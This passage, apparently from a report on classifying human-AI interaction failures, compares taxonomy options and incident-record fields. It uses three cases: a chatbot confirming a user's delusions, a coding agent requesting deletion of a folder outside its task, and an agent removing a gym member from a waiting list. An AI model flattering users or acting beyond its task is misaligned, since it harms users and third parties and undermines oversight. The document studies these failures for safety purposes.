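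It also isn't obvious what the constraint should be for the spiral. "The user must never hold a false belief" would require a chatbot's maker to control what people think. A narrower constraint, such as "the chatbot must not present its own agreement as evidence", is more acceptable, but the worker could still spiral even if the chatbot obeyed it.

### The options applied to the three cases

The table gives one plausible entry for each combination. The terms for arrangements under "Separate fields" come from Chiodo and colleagues.

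| Option | Wrong suggestion accepted | Approval given unread | Delusional spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | Wrong label only | Destructive command only | Confirming replies only |
| Machine's tendency | Mislabels some melanomas, if this recurs | Sends many similar requests | Confirms a suspicious user's fears |
| Person's error | Accepted wrong advice | Approved without reading | Treated agreement as evidence |
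| Interaction class | Wrong advice displaced a correct judgement | Approval became routine | Each reinforced the other's claims |
| Separate fields | Wrong label; doctor gave up a correct view; endpoint action | Destructive command; developer didn't read it; trivial monitoring | Repeated agreement; growing conviction; involved interaction |
| Failure of control | The disagreement didn't lead to a second examination | Only a tired developer stood between the agent and the records | Nothing in the product or outside it brought in contrary evidence |

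The first row shows how much a taxonomy can miss by leaving the person out. The deletion command might have been correct in another folder, so an engineer looking only at the agent might not see why it mattered. In the mole case, however, most of the options lead to a useful repair because the program's error and the doctor's response are both easy to identify.

### How the options compare

Five criteria matter most for practical use: whether coders would agree, whether the label suggests a remedy, whether a developer can test for the failure before release, whether the label could lead to unfair blame, and whether it still applies when the system becomes more autonomous. Nobody has compared all six options by experiment, so the ratings below are judgements.

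| Option | Coders agree | Suggests a remedy | Testable before release | Risk of unfair blame | Survives more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | Likely | For the machine only | Yes, without users | Some, for developers | Yes |
| Machine's tendency | Likely, if a test defines it | For the machine only | Yes, with scripted users | Some, for developers | Mostly |
| Person's error | Likely, but perhaps misleadingly | Often only more care or training | Yes, with real users | High, for users | Often not |
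| Interaction class | Possible, with clear criteria | Yes, if the class is narrow | Yes, with real users | Some, for users | Partly |
| Separate fields | Likely on each field, less so on all | Yes, often several | Yes, but the pair needs real users | Low | Yes |
| Failure of control | Unknown | Yes, including for the organisation | Partly, by analysing the design | Low for users, some for managers | Yes |

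The unread approval shows the difference in autonomy most clearly. Suppose the firm stops asking for approvals and lets the agent work all day, with a summary in the evening. The label "approved without reading" no longer applies, although the agent can still delete customer records. With separate fields, a coder changes only the entry for the arrangement and can compare incidents from before and after the change. The constraint against losing customer records stays the same.

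The field for the arrangement needs more than two values, though. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their "high" level of autonomy includes both a user who approves a plan in advance and one who sees only a summary afterwards. Only the first user could have stopped the agent.

To test a system before release, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the model and task fixed, varying the arrangement, and checking whether users could see, stop and undo a failure. For the coding agent, a firm could randomly assign developers to approve every command, approve only risky ones, or read a summary afterwards, and plant the same harmless fake error in each group. The results would fit into separate fields.

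Whether someone is blamed unfairly depends partly on who reads the record. An entry under "person's error" could make the developer a moral crumple zone, but a full analysis of control could shift the blame to the manager who approved the settings. Leveson advises looking for the reasons behind an error instead of someone to punish, but no choice of category can ensure that an employer does so.

Separate fields seem the best choice for a shared database, because researchers can later regroup the records by the machine's tendency, the person's error or the kind of interaction. They couldn't do this with an entry labelled only "user error", which omits what the machine did and how many requests the user had already seen. A full analysis of control is worth the extra work for serious incidents, where investigators can interview people and inspect the organisation. A developer running thousands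 of automated tests still needs a list of machine tendencies, because those are what such tests can measure.

### What an incident record would need

None of this works if the record lacks the facts. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two public databases they used records how autonomously the system was running, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, or who bore the harm. The options differ in how much of this they require:

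| Option | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Leave out | Model version, settings, exact input and output |
| Machine's tendency | The same, plus repeated runs and the earlier messages that may have triggered the behaviour |
| Person's error | What the person did, saw and knew, how long they had, and the right answer |
| Interaction class | The whole exchange in order, including earlier sessions |
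| Separate fields | Facts about the machine and the person, plus the level of autonomy, the checkpoints and the number of actions since the last human input |
| Failure of control | The constraint, who was supposed to enforce it, what they believed, what feedback they received, who chose the arrangement and what had recently changed |

A usable record of the unread approval could be quite short:

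- *Machine's part:* the agent requested a command that deleted a folder outside its task.
- *Person's part:* the developer approved the request 0.8 seconds after it appeared, without opening the details.
- *What the person could see:* the command, but not the list of files it would delete.
- *Arrangement:* approve or refuse each command; this was the 61st request that afternoon.
- *Chance to stop or undo it:* one checkpoint before the deletion, and no backup afterwards.
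- *Who bore the harm:* customers who had never used the agent.
- *Who chose the arrangement:* the firm, which had required approval of every command since the previous month.

The record includes the time, 0.8 seconds, but not a judgment that the developer was careless. Leveson recommends keeping facts separate from interpretation because operators, managers and engineers may explain the same accident differently. Someone who later classifies the failure can decide whether 0.8 seconds was long enough to read the command, and another person can check that decision.

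A record of a failure needs a separate field for the person harmed, because that person may have had no part in the interaction. In one of Wang and colleagues' incidents, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't. A record that covered only the user and the agent would omit that member.

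For the mole case, the record should include what the doctor thought before seeing the label. For the spiral, it should include all three weeks of conversations, how certain the worker was at the start, if known, and what happened outside the chat, such as a friend's attempt to disagree.

Such logs are too private for a public database. Its operators could publish the coded fields and, with the worker's consent, let approved researchers see the conversations. Records of how quickly employees click are also sensitive, and employees who expect to be disciplined over them may stop reporting incidents. A firm also has to collect most of these facts before anything goes wrong, since it can't find out afterwards how long a request was on the screen if the software never stored the time.
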